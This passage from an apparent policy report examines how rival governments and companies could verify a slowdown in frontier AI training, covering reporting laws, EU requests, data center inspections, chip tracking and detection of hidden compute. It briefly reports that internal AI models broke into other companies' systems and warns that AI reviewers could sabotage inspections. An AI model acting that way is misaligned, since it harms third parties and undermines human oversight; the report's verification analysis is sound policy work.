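All these penalties depend on someone discovering the lie. The AI Office can evaluate models, interview a company's staff, and receive anonymous reports through its whistleblower channel. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that EU law also punishes incomplete answers to formal requests for information. This is useful because a developer is more likely to omit a cluster than to invent a figure, but the AI Office must know enough to ask about the omission.

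### What Washington still can't see

The US government has no legal right to regular figures on training compute. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would change this, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, have stalled in Congress. Executive Order 14409, the current federal order on advanced AI, directs agencies to assess how models might be used in cyberattacks and cyberdefense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Such assessments reveal little about how fast a company is building its next model.

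According to IFP, the government would need several kinds of information to follow automated AI research, including how companies divide compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and customers, how much better their internal models are than those on sale, and how often people review the work they delegate to AI. Companies now disclose most of this voluntarily and in part, or not at all. State laws don't fill the gap. IFP says neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its internal models had broken into other companies' systems.

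The stalled bills would add information about the dangers of AI models rather than the pace of their development. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal models and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes a little closer to addressing pace, since it would cover internal models with a demonstrated ability to materially accelerate AI research. A company could comply with both without disclosing how many chips it uses for training.

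IFP wants companies to publish the missing figures voluntarily and opposes a legal requirement. It argues that leading companies in both countries probably know the general technical facts already, and that the public interest in company figures outweighs commercial secrecy. This is plausible for compute splits, but less so for the date of the next training run. If disclosure stays voluntary, however, a racing developer can decline, and the US government could not certify that every American company had slowed down.

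IFP also proposes giving CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside the companies. Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's current budget at $15 million. Government staff inside a company could see when a training run starts, as METR's staff can, but would depend less on the company's goodwill.

### What a developer could report without being asked

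Without waiting for Congress, a developer could fill in the Commerce Department's abandoned quarterly report, send it to the department, and publish a copy. The report would list the developer's large runs and its plans for the next six months. The federal law on false statements generally covers voluntary submissions too, so a domestic competitor would have a legal reason to believe the figures, which it wouldn't have if they appeared only in a blog post.

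The report would need careful wording, because a statement such as "Anthropic began no pretraining run above 10^26 FLOP between November and January" could be true even if a subsidiary had begun one, or if the company had begun four runs of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and planned to combine the results. A useful report would cover every affiliate, every rented chip and all training above a much lower limit. It would also give the expected date of the next large run and commit the company to reporting any change to that date within days.

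Cloud companies could check part of a developer's report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies confirm the notice before providing the chips. The board warns that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks, and that developers could avoid the system by renting chips in another country. The check also fails when the developer owns the data center, as Google does, because it would be confirming its own notices.

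### What a foreign government could learn

The Chinese government can read American reporting laws but usually not the reports that companies file. It may also assume that the US government wants American companies to stay ahead and would tolerate a false report that helped them. If so, legal penalties would do little to convince it that the reports are true, because the US government decides whether to prosecute. A public prosecution of a leading American developer for a false report would probably be more convincing than any increase in the maximum fine.

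The US government could announce what the confidential reports show, for example that no American company had begun a run above 10^27 FLOP that quarter. If the Chinese government thought there was a 75% chance that the US would cover for a cheating company, but otherwise trusted the announcement, its estimate of the probability that American companies were showing restraint would rise only from 30% to about 36%. It could trust the announcement more if intelligence or satellite images supported it.

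Published totals would give Beijing more precise information. Suppose four American developers report 3, 2, 2 and 1 × 10^27 FLOP of training in a quarter, and the Commerce Department publishes only the sum, 8 × 10^27. If the sum fell to 3 × 10^27 and stayed there for a year, Beijing would have some evidence that the whole country had slowed down. A fall in one quarter might only mean that several runs had just finished. The total would help a domestic competitor much less. The company that reported 3 × 10^27 could work out that the other three had used 5 × 10^27 between them, but if their combined figure later fell, it couldn't tell which of them had cut back. California's emergency office must similarly publish anonymous, combined information about safety incidents every year from 2027.

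The Chinese government can't check the reports behind a total compiled by the American government, just as it can't check American announcements. Both governments might trust a regulator more if it was independent of both and received reports from companies in both countries.

### The EU AI Office as a shared recipient

The AI Office can already demand documents from American and Chinese developers under the same law and fine either for a false answer. AP names OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies the office monitors. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, the office sent its first binding requests for information. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, and also Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ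 العملي* (2026).

One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Neither set was about the pace of development, but the AI Office could also ask for training compute, since developers must record it in their technical documentation.

Suppose Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot each promised not to sell a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP before July. The AI Office could request the compute figures for every model that either company sells in Europe and compare them with the limit. It could not simply pass the figures to Washington or Beijing, because the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets. But both companies could agree in advance to let it publish only whether each had stayed within the limit.

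Each government would have reason to trust that answer more than its rival's, because the EU has no leading developer to protect from either side. But the EU, which AP calls "a distant third" in AI, wants to catch up, so American and Chinese companies might fear that their figures would help European competitors. The US government also already resents the EU's large fines on American technology companies.

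The most serious limit is that the AI Act applies only to models placed on the EU market. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, as well as models used only for military or national security purposes. If a developer kept its best model for its own researchers, the AI Office would probably have no right to be notified. A Chinese company could also train a model solely for its home market without notifying the office. For such models, the absence of a notification would not be evidence of restraint. Developers of the most capable open-weight models must follow the same rules as other developers if they offer them in Europe, which matters for China because its leading developers often release their weights.

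The notification also can't show exactly when a run started. The imaginary cluster passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days, but its owner may know months earlier that it will. Two developers could send notices in September even if one started training that week and the other waited until January. To help the AI Office check a delay, a developer could volunteer separate notices when it schedules, starts and finishes a run, including runs for models it doesn't intend to sell. The AI Office would need enough technical staff to check these notices. It was hiring 38 more people in summer 2026, for work that also includes deepfakes and chatbot labels.

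### What the US–China dialogue covers

The US and Chinese governments could also tell each other directly about large training runs, but their talks on AI have so far dealt with accidents and military use. The first formal round, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security advisor during those talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries did agree later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

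In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

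The clearest result since then came from Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. His remarks gave Beijing little reason to think American companies would slow down.

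None of these announcements covers notice of training runs. Adding it would be harder than adding another kind of incident, because a government that reports a run reveals its companies' plans even when nothing has gone wrong. IFP suggests more modest steps for the dialogue, such as developing common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and discussing which verification technologies the two countries would accept and who would operate them.

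Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an incident channel depends on each government first requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Reporting on training runs also has to start at home, because Washington can't give Beijing reliable figures for American training while American companies are free to withhold them.

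## Opening data centers and laboratories to inspection

A developer could also let rivals send their own people to inspect its facilities. Chinese engineers who had walked through an American data center wouldn't need to rely on Washington or METR to know what it contained. But they would learn mostly about physical things, such as chips, cables and electricity use.

### What visitors can see

In the basic checks Scher and Thiergart list, visitors would count the chips, use unique identifiers to confirm that they are the declared ones, and look for signs of tampering. They would also compare the site's actual power draw with what the declared chips should use, since a large excess could mean undeclared chips.

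Labels are weak evidence of what a server contains. Saleem, in *NVIDIA Asks Super Micro Computer (SMCI) To Investigate*, reports that Nvidia asked a server maker to look into how restricted chips had reached China, including the use of forged serial numbers. Visitors should therefore open some servers themselves.

Inspectors can also trace the network to check for fast links between racks, which large pretraining runs need. A hall without these links is poorly suited to pretraining, but one with them could be used for either training or inference. Heat, fan noise and power meters show whether the racks are running.

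None of this reliably shows whether a running chip is training a model or serving customers. The racks look much the same either way, and the people who start the jobs usually work somewhere else. Baker and colleagues think measurements such as power draw may help to distinguish the two, but are too coarse to check compliance with a rule against a specific kind of training or use. A visitor who found a pretraining job could disprove a claimed pause, but finding none would not confirm it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetry among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

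### One day at a 100-megawatt site

Suppose a developer invites six visitors to spend eight hours at a 100-megawatt data center. It declares 70,400 H100s, with eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, which makes 8,800 servers in 2,200 racks. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the site at full load should draw

70,400 × 1.4 kW ≈ 98.6 MW.

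The visitors work in three pairs. They spend an hour counting racks, two hours checking meters and cables, and five hours opening servers that they pick at random from a floor plan. Each pair takes 15 minutes per server, so together they can open 60. If 5% of the servers were empty or held the wrong chips, the visitors would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%. If only 1% were, the probability would be 45%.

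The power check is less precise. If the visitors can predict the site's consumption only to within 5%, about 3,500 undeclared chips could go unnoticed. In 90 days at 40% utilization, those chips could do about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a quarter of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. The developer could hide more chips by running its declared ones below full load during the visit.

| The visitors could report | They could not report |
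|---|---|
| The site has 2,200 racks and roughly the declared number and type of chips | Whether the chips were training a model or serving customers |
| It drew about as much power as expected | Whether a few thousand extra chips were running |
| Fast links connect the racks, so a large pretraining run is possible | Whether such a run had taken place or would start soon |
| Nearly all the racks were running | What they had been computing the day before |
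| The rooms they entered matched the floor plan | What the developer's other sites were doing |

A rival would learn almost nothing about a postponed training run like Anthropic's from this kind of inspection. It would be much better evidence for a claim that the developer had switched off the whole site. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 70,400 chips idle for six weeks would cost about $142 million. The developer could more cheaply unplug the fast links between racks and keep serving customers, though that would restrict pretraining more than reinforcement learning.

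### Short notice, cameras and seals

Even an accurate chip count can soon go out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes smuggling schemes in which companies removed AI chips from servers after an inspection. A developer could move declared chips to a secret site in the same way.

Repeated visits make this riskier. Suppose a developer has promised to keep the links between racks unplugged but secretly reconnects them for 90 days. If inspectors come on four random days a year, the chance that at least one visit falls within those 90 days is

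1 − (275 ÷ 365)^4 ≈ 68%.

With twelve visits a year, it is about 97%. The visits work only if the developer can't undo the violation before the inspectors get in. Unplugging thousands of cables could take days, so a few hours' notice would be safe. But a developer could save a training run, stop it, and load a customer model onto the same chips before the inspectors entered. Short-notice visits are therefore much better for checking hardware than for checking how it is used.

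Suppliers could make some of these visits. According to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), Nvidia reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. A domestic competitor might trust such a check, but a foreign government would worry that the supplier might overlook problems to keep its customer.

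Inspectors could leave cameras and seals in place between visits. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The cameras would help show that nobody had removed chips or interfered with monitoring equipment. Seals on unused network ports would show whether anyone had reconnected cables. The IAEA also inspects some facilities during construction, and doing the same at a new data center could rule out hidden rooms.

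Repairs would complicate inspection. If 5% of the chips in the example failed each year, technicians would replace nearly ten a day. Somebody would have to watch each repair, or check the recordings and replace the seals later. That favors stationing inspectors at the site permanently. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the plant's own government, however, so they are a precedent for permanent inspection but not for admitting a rival.

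### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined, shows how a host can admit foreign inspectors without showing them everything. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the host can't refuse. But the host may negotiate what the inspectors see, an arrangement diplomats call *managed access*.

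Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the host of an inspection remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The two sides negotiate which places the inspectors will enter and what they will do there. The host can limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals or their breakdown products. If there are too many buildings to open, it can let the inspectors choose a certain number at random. When it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

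A data center operator could copy most of these rules. It could cover screens and labels that name customers, agree on a route with inspectors, and let them choose which racks to open. An approved program could test a job and report only whether it broke the rules, much as a chemical test reports only whether a banned substance is present. But shrouding works better in a chemical plant, because inspectors can test a sample for nerve agent without learning how the plant makes its legal products. In a data center, the code and weights a developer most wants to hide are also the best evidence of what it has been doing.

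The delay before inspectors can enter is also a problem. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice and can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. In the meantime, inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site, which helps because chemical weapons and the equipment for making them are difficult to move unseen. Watching vehicles would not stop a developer from sending a trained model elsewhere over a network cable.

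The convention also gives hosts some say over who comes. Under Part II of the annex, on the same US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, governments receive inspectors' names and nationalities in advance and state whether they accept each one. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, as Scher notes, even though the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention. A developer that offers access should therefore invite rivals on fixed terms and not wait for one to make an accusation, since a racing developer could also safely offer access if it expected nobody to accept.

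### Whole-Lab Inspection

Inspectors could learn much more inside the company than in its data centers. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which the United States and China would each admit the other's inspectors to their frontier companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could question staff. They could also read company messages, work logs, code and compute telemetry (automatic records of what the chips are doing), but could not change anything.

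Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety argue that a slowdown could start before the technical methods described in the earlier section on clusters are ready. They say companies already save records of their experiments and computing jobs, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask whether they were capabilities research. They could also limit how long AI agents work on their own, check that a data center was set up only for inference, and measure how much post-training had improved a model. Choussat and Khoja think this could sustain a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better tools.

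Such access would be an excellent way to check Anthropic's delay. An inspector could read the schedule from September, ask the engineers why it changed, and see what the reserved chips were used for in November. To deceive her, a company would have to falsify its messages, code and job records consistently, every day, while its staff kept working.

An obvious objection is that inspectors would learn the company's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that employees already spread some of these secrets by changing jobs and publishing research, and that foreign governments can already steal most of the rest through spies and cyberattacks. This reply is only partly convincing. If China could already read everything inside Anthropic, it would know whether Anthropic had paused and wouldn't need inspectors. Formal access must therefore reveal much more than spying does. The argument about theft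 also doesn't apply to a competing company such as Google, which can't legally steal Anthropic's code.

Another objection is that a country could run a secret project somewhere else. Choussat and Khoja answer that only a few companies make advanced chips, so auditors could compare production and sales records with declared compute, then check satellite images and electricity use. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee gives some reason to doubt this. It describes an alleged scheme to illegally sell servers with advanced Nvidia chips in China, which it says Nvidia failed to detect.

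Governments might also exclude their classified projects from inspection. Choussat and Khoja suggest that either side could respond with export controls or sabotage if the other refused inspection. That threat may deter refusals, but it would make inspection look less like reassurance, and a private company couldn't make such a threat.

They also underestimate how much inspectors would have to read. Humans couldn't keep up with Anthropic's roughly 30,000 AI agents. Choussat and Khoja suggest using AI, including the company's own agents, to search the records, but a suspicious government would be unwise to trust a rival's agents to report on their owner. Scher warns that the AI reviewers must resist manipulation and not sabotage the inspection. An outside AI would be safer, but it would need to run somewhere both sides trusted, which brings back some of the technical problems the proposal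 was meant to avoid.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more cautious about the lessons of earlier inspections. It concludes that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones, but only after substantial preparation, including secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information. The disagreement is mostly about what governments would tolerate. Human inspectors might be enough if both governments would let a rival read their companies' code. Otherwise, they need technology that reveals less.

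### Interviews and records for research that needs little compute

Some capabilities research needs so few chips that no data center visit would find it. Scher cites a study that found developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, for around half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days at 40% utilization, and they fit in one of the 8,800 servers in the 100-megawatt example.

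Inspectors would therefore have to learn about this research from people and documents. Under Scher's recordkeeping scheme, a company would keep meeting notes, code changes and computing records, and give inspectors the ones they asked for. Inspectors could then compare these with the company's products. If a new model used a training method that did not appear in the notes, the company would have to explain where it came from. Scher considers this scheme easier to accept than resident auditors but weaker as evidence, because the company keeps the records itself.

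Registering research plans in advance would make violations harder to excuse. For example, a team that registered a safety project but spent the month improving a training recipe could not easily claim it was an accident. Scher also suggests having five or more employees from different divisions sign statements that no prohibited research is under way. He admits that a highly competent cheater could get around this.

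Interviews can help inspectors because it is hard to get many people to tell the same lie. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a secret project could be much smaller. Suppose 40 of a company's 1,000 researchers know about one, and inspectors interview 50 at random. The inspectors have about an 88% chance of speaking to at least one of the 40. If each of those 40 has only a one-in-five chance of giving the secret away when interviewed, the inspectors' chance of learning about the project falls to about a third.

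Better lie detectors would make staff interviews more useful, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Limiting interviews to a short list of agreed questions would protect trade secrets, but it would also let staff rehearse their answers. Interviews will become less useful as AI takes over research, because fewer people will know what the company is doing.

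Scher focuses mainly on research that an international agreement would ban, and he expects that making it illegal would greatly reduce it. A voluntary slowdown has no legal force, so a researcher who quietly kept improving Anthropic's next model would at most be breaking company policy, and her manager might approve.

Ideas from small experiments matter most when a developer uses them in a large training run, so Scher recommends reviewing the code of such runs for new methods. A developer that has postponed a run would therefore let inspectors read its training code in November and again in January. If the second version contained a dozen improvements, a rival would know that the developer had spent the delay on capabilities research.

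### What one company could offer alone

A developer that owns its data centers could invite visitors immediately, but one that rents them, as Anthropic mostly does, would need the owners' consent. A developer could also give an outside evaluator nearly all the access that Choussat and Khoja describe. Anthropic has already given METR part of this access, but not details of model architecture, which inspectors could work out from the code.

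Admitting inspectors from a foreign government would be harder. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the order covered its own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model and explains that giving a foreigner access inside the country can count as an export. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models, but a government that briefly barred even the company's foreign employees would be unlikely to let Chinese officials read Anthropic's code.

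The US government also decides who gets a visa, so even a data center tour would need its approval. There is little sign that it would agree. Bessent's plans for the US–China dialogue, as described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), don't mention inspections. If the visits were mutual, the Chinese government would have to approve them too.

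A company could start with a smaller offer by asking Washington to approve one visit by engineers from a third country, who would count chips and seal network ports but see no code. It could offer more if a Chinese developer accepted a similar visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building an incomplete system early, so that governments have precedents they can extend quickly once they have the political will.

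## Compute that was never declared

An engineer who counted every chip in the data centers a developer showed her still wouldn't know whether it had more chips elsewhere. Every measure described so far has this weakness, because compute totals, audited splits, hashed job logs and sealed network ports cover only the chips that the developer has listed.

### Hidden work and hidden chips

Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer could use compute without declaring it. It could do undeclared work on a declared cluster, for example by training a model on chips that it reports as idle, or it could use a cluster that it never declared. An undeclared cluster could be in its own building or in part of a data center that inspectors already know about.

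Recomputation, power meters and job records can expose hidden work on known chips. Satellite images can't, because the building looks the same whatever the chips are running. If the cluster itself is unknown, somebody has to find the chips before those methods can be used.

A verifier who is good at detecting only hidden work or only hidden clusters gains little, because a cheating developer will choose the method she is worse at detecting. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the overall chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance of catching it when the developer uses that method. If a verifier would catch hidden work 90% of the time but a hidden cluster only 40% of the time, she should expect to catch a competent cheater about 40% of the time. A developer could also combine the two methods and stay below the limit for each. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as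 setting the limit for each method at half the overall limit.

### What 60,000 missing chips could do

Suppose a developer has one million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. An audit with an error of 6% could leave 60,000 of them unexplained. At 40% utilization for 90 days, they would deliver

60,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

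That is nearly twice the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Developers don't publish totals for the largest runs of 2026, so comparing it with those is harder. If the same developer openly put half of its million chips into one run for 90 days, it would use about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as the hidden run. If the compute needed for a given performance still halves every eight months, the hidden run could match a run of that larger size done two years earlier. A developer couldn't win an open race with a hidden run of this size, but it could gain a lot on rivals that had really stopped.

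It could also use the chips for experiments. If it had cut capabilities R&D to 19% of its compute, as in Larsen and Dean's example, another 60,000 chips would increase that research by nearly a third.

The 60,000 chips would draw about 84 megawatts at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed for the 100-megawatt site in the previous section. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses about 1 kilowatt per chip, which gives 60 megawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's data center profile *Google Omaha* lists about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for the site's computers, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At the projected ratio, 60,000 H100-equivalents would need only 26 megawatts before cooling. A hidden cluster with the same computing power will therefore become harder to find by its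 electricity use.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A verifier who knew how many chips these companies had produced could subtract the declared ones and look for the rest.

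Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has so far traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. A hidden cluster of 60,000 chips would be only 0.3% of the total, so global production figures can't rule it out.

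Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's map of data centers covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The share is low partly because Epoch looked mainly for the largest sites.

Sales and customs records become less reliable once chips change hands. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made two estimates and combined them:

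- The diversion estimate starts from indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate sales channels, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this for false or exaggerated allegations, then increases it for smuggling that nobody has reported. The median result is 530,000.
- The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that never pass through a dealer. Selling the chips isn't illegal in China, so reporters can talk to dealers. The median result is 700,000.

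The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's median guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is 25%. The main text gives a 90% range of 10–80%, while a note gives 10–60%. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

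Comparing two sets of records exposed a gap in one of the largest cases in the diversion estimate. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. The gap isn't proof of smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

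These estimates matter most to the US government, which might have to judge a Chinese promise of restraint. Even if every Chinese developer opened its declared data centers to inspection, Washington's estimate of smuggled chips would still be uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice US rules generally permit.

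### Contracts, invoices and electricity

Renting 60,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost a developer about $259 million, or 2.6% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An auditor with access to the full accounts would have a good chance of noticing such a payment. A rival with only the published total would not, because prices and discounts could easily explain a difference of that size.

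Buying the chips would leave a bigger trace. Epoch values Megaspeed's missing 111,000 H100-equivalents at about $1.7 billion, so 60,000 would cost roughly $900 million. But if an affiliate or partner paid, the purchase might not appear in the developer's accounts. Auditors therefore also need to see the accounts of related companies, and cloud suppliers should confirm what they rented to each one.

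Electricity bills are another way to find undeclared chips. Data centers draw a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern as data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The 60,000-chip cluster would draw power in the same range, so someone would still have to find out what was inside the building. Utility records also leave out electricity a site generates itself.

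### Satellite and infrared images

Satellite images are most useful for finding large sites with their own cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may fail below that. They base this on a single test, in which an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

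Cooling explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but usually needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles what hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs. A whole cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container.

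Searching for smaller sites also produces more false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 2% of 10,000 ordinary data centers, investigators would have 200 sites to visit.

A site with 60,000 chips would probably be visible if nobody tried to hide it, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes only data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide, and predicts that governments could locate large sites within days or weeks. It also states that ruling out a secret project on undeclared chips would be a significant challenge.

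The satellite company SatVu says its infrared images, which record heat, can show activity day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters, DataCentreNews UK reports. If that is right, a rival could check whether a data center that a developer claimed to have switched off was still running. But the rival couldn't tell from the heat whose work the chips were doing. Epoch, for example, can only speculate that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site. A rival could therefore know about every large data center in the country and still not know which ones contained a particular developer's undeclared chips.

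A developer could also split one training run across many smaller sites, which is another reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips. MIRI, the research institute that employed them, points out in its *Summary* of their work that monitoring only large data centers would encourage cheaters to spread their computing across smaller ones.

### Suppliers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

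A hidden cluster needs people to order, install and repair the equipment. Suppliers may notice an unusual order, but they know less about what happens to the equipment after delivery. Employees can know much more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a large network of secret sites would require so many technicians that a cheater could never be sure they would all stay silent.

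Suppose 200 people know about a hidden cluster, and each has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the result falls to 18%. Baker and colleagues similarly say that a whistleblower program's effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. It would need to offer protection and a safe way to make contact. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests that Congress could authorize a whistleblower program against chip smuggling and that US intelligence agencies could give smuggling higher priority.

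Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit sources without the developer's consent, which a competing company can't legally do. But a government may be unable to show other governments its evidence without exposing the source. Developers also get little benefit from secret evidence of their restraint unless the rival government acts on it.

### How weak checks combine

None of these sources has to be reliable alone. Suppose a rival has six ways of finding a hidden cluster, and each has a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

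1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the cheater can block all six at once, for example because one official controls the records that all of them use. If he can't, each check has a 60% chance. Each check still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but the combined chance is only

0.5 × (1 − 0.4^6) ≈ 50%.

In the case where the checks are not independent, adding more of the same kind would never raise the chance of detecting a hidden cluster above 50%. If a rival started with a 30% belief in restraint, finding nothing would raise that belief to about 78% with independent checks and 46% without them. These figures assume that a racing developer would certainly have a hidden cluster and that the checks never raise false alarms.

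The three estimates of chip smuggling are not independent, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. CNAS analysts estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that estimate and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch also took parts of its resale model from CNAS.

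The two estimates that Epoch averages also draw on some of the same cases. The diversion estimate ranges from 180,000 to 1.6 million and the resale estimate from 230,000 to 2.3 million, but the combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range when the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Because these estimates share cases, the true uncertainty may be larger. Epoch did correct for a similar problem within its resale estimate, where treating three parts of 2025 as independent would have made the year's total look too precise.

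A developer can improve the odds of detecting undeclared compute by offering checks that would fail for different reasons, such as its landlord's invoices, its utility's meter readings and interviews with its technicians. Three audits that all relied on the developer's own list of sites would add hardly anything to a single audit, because all three could miss the same unlisted site.

### Why a state is harder to check than a company

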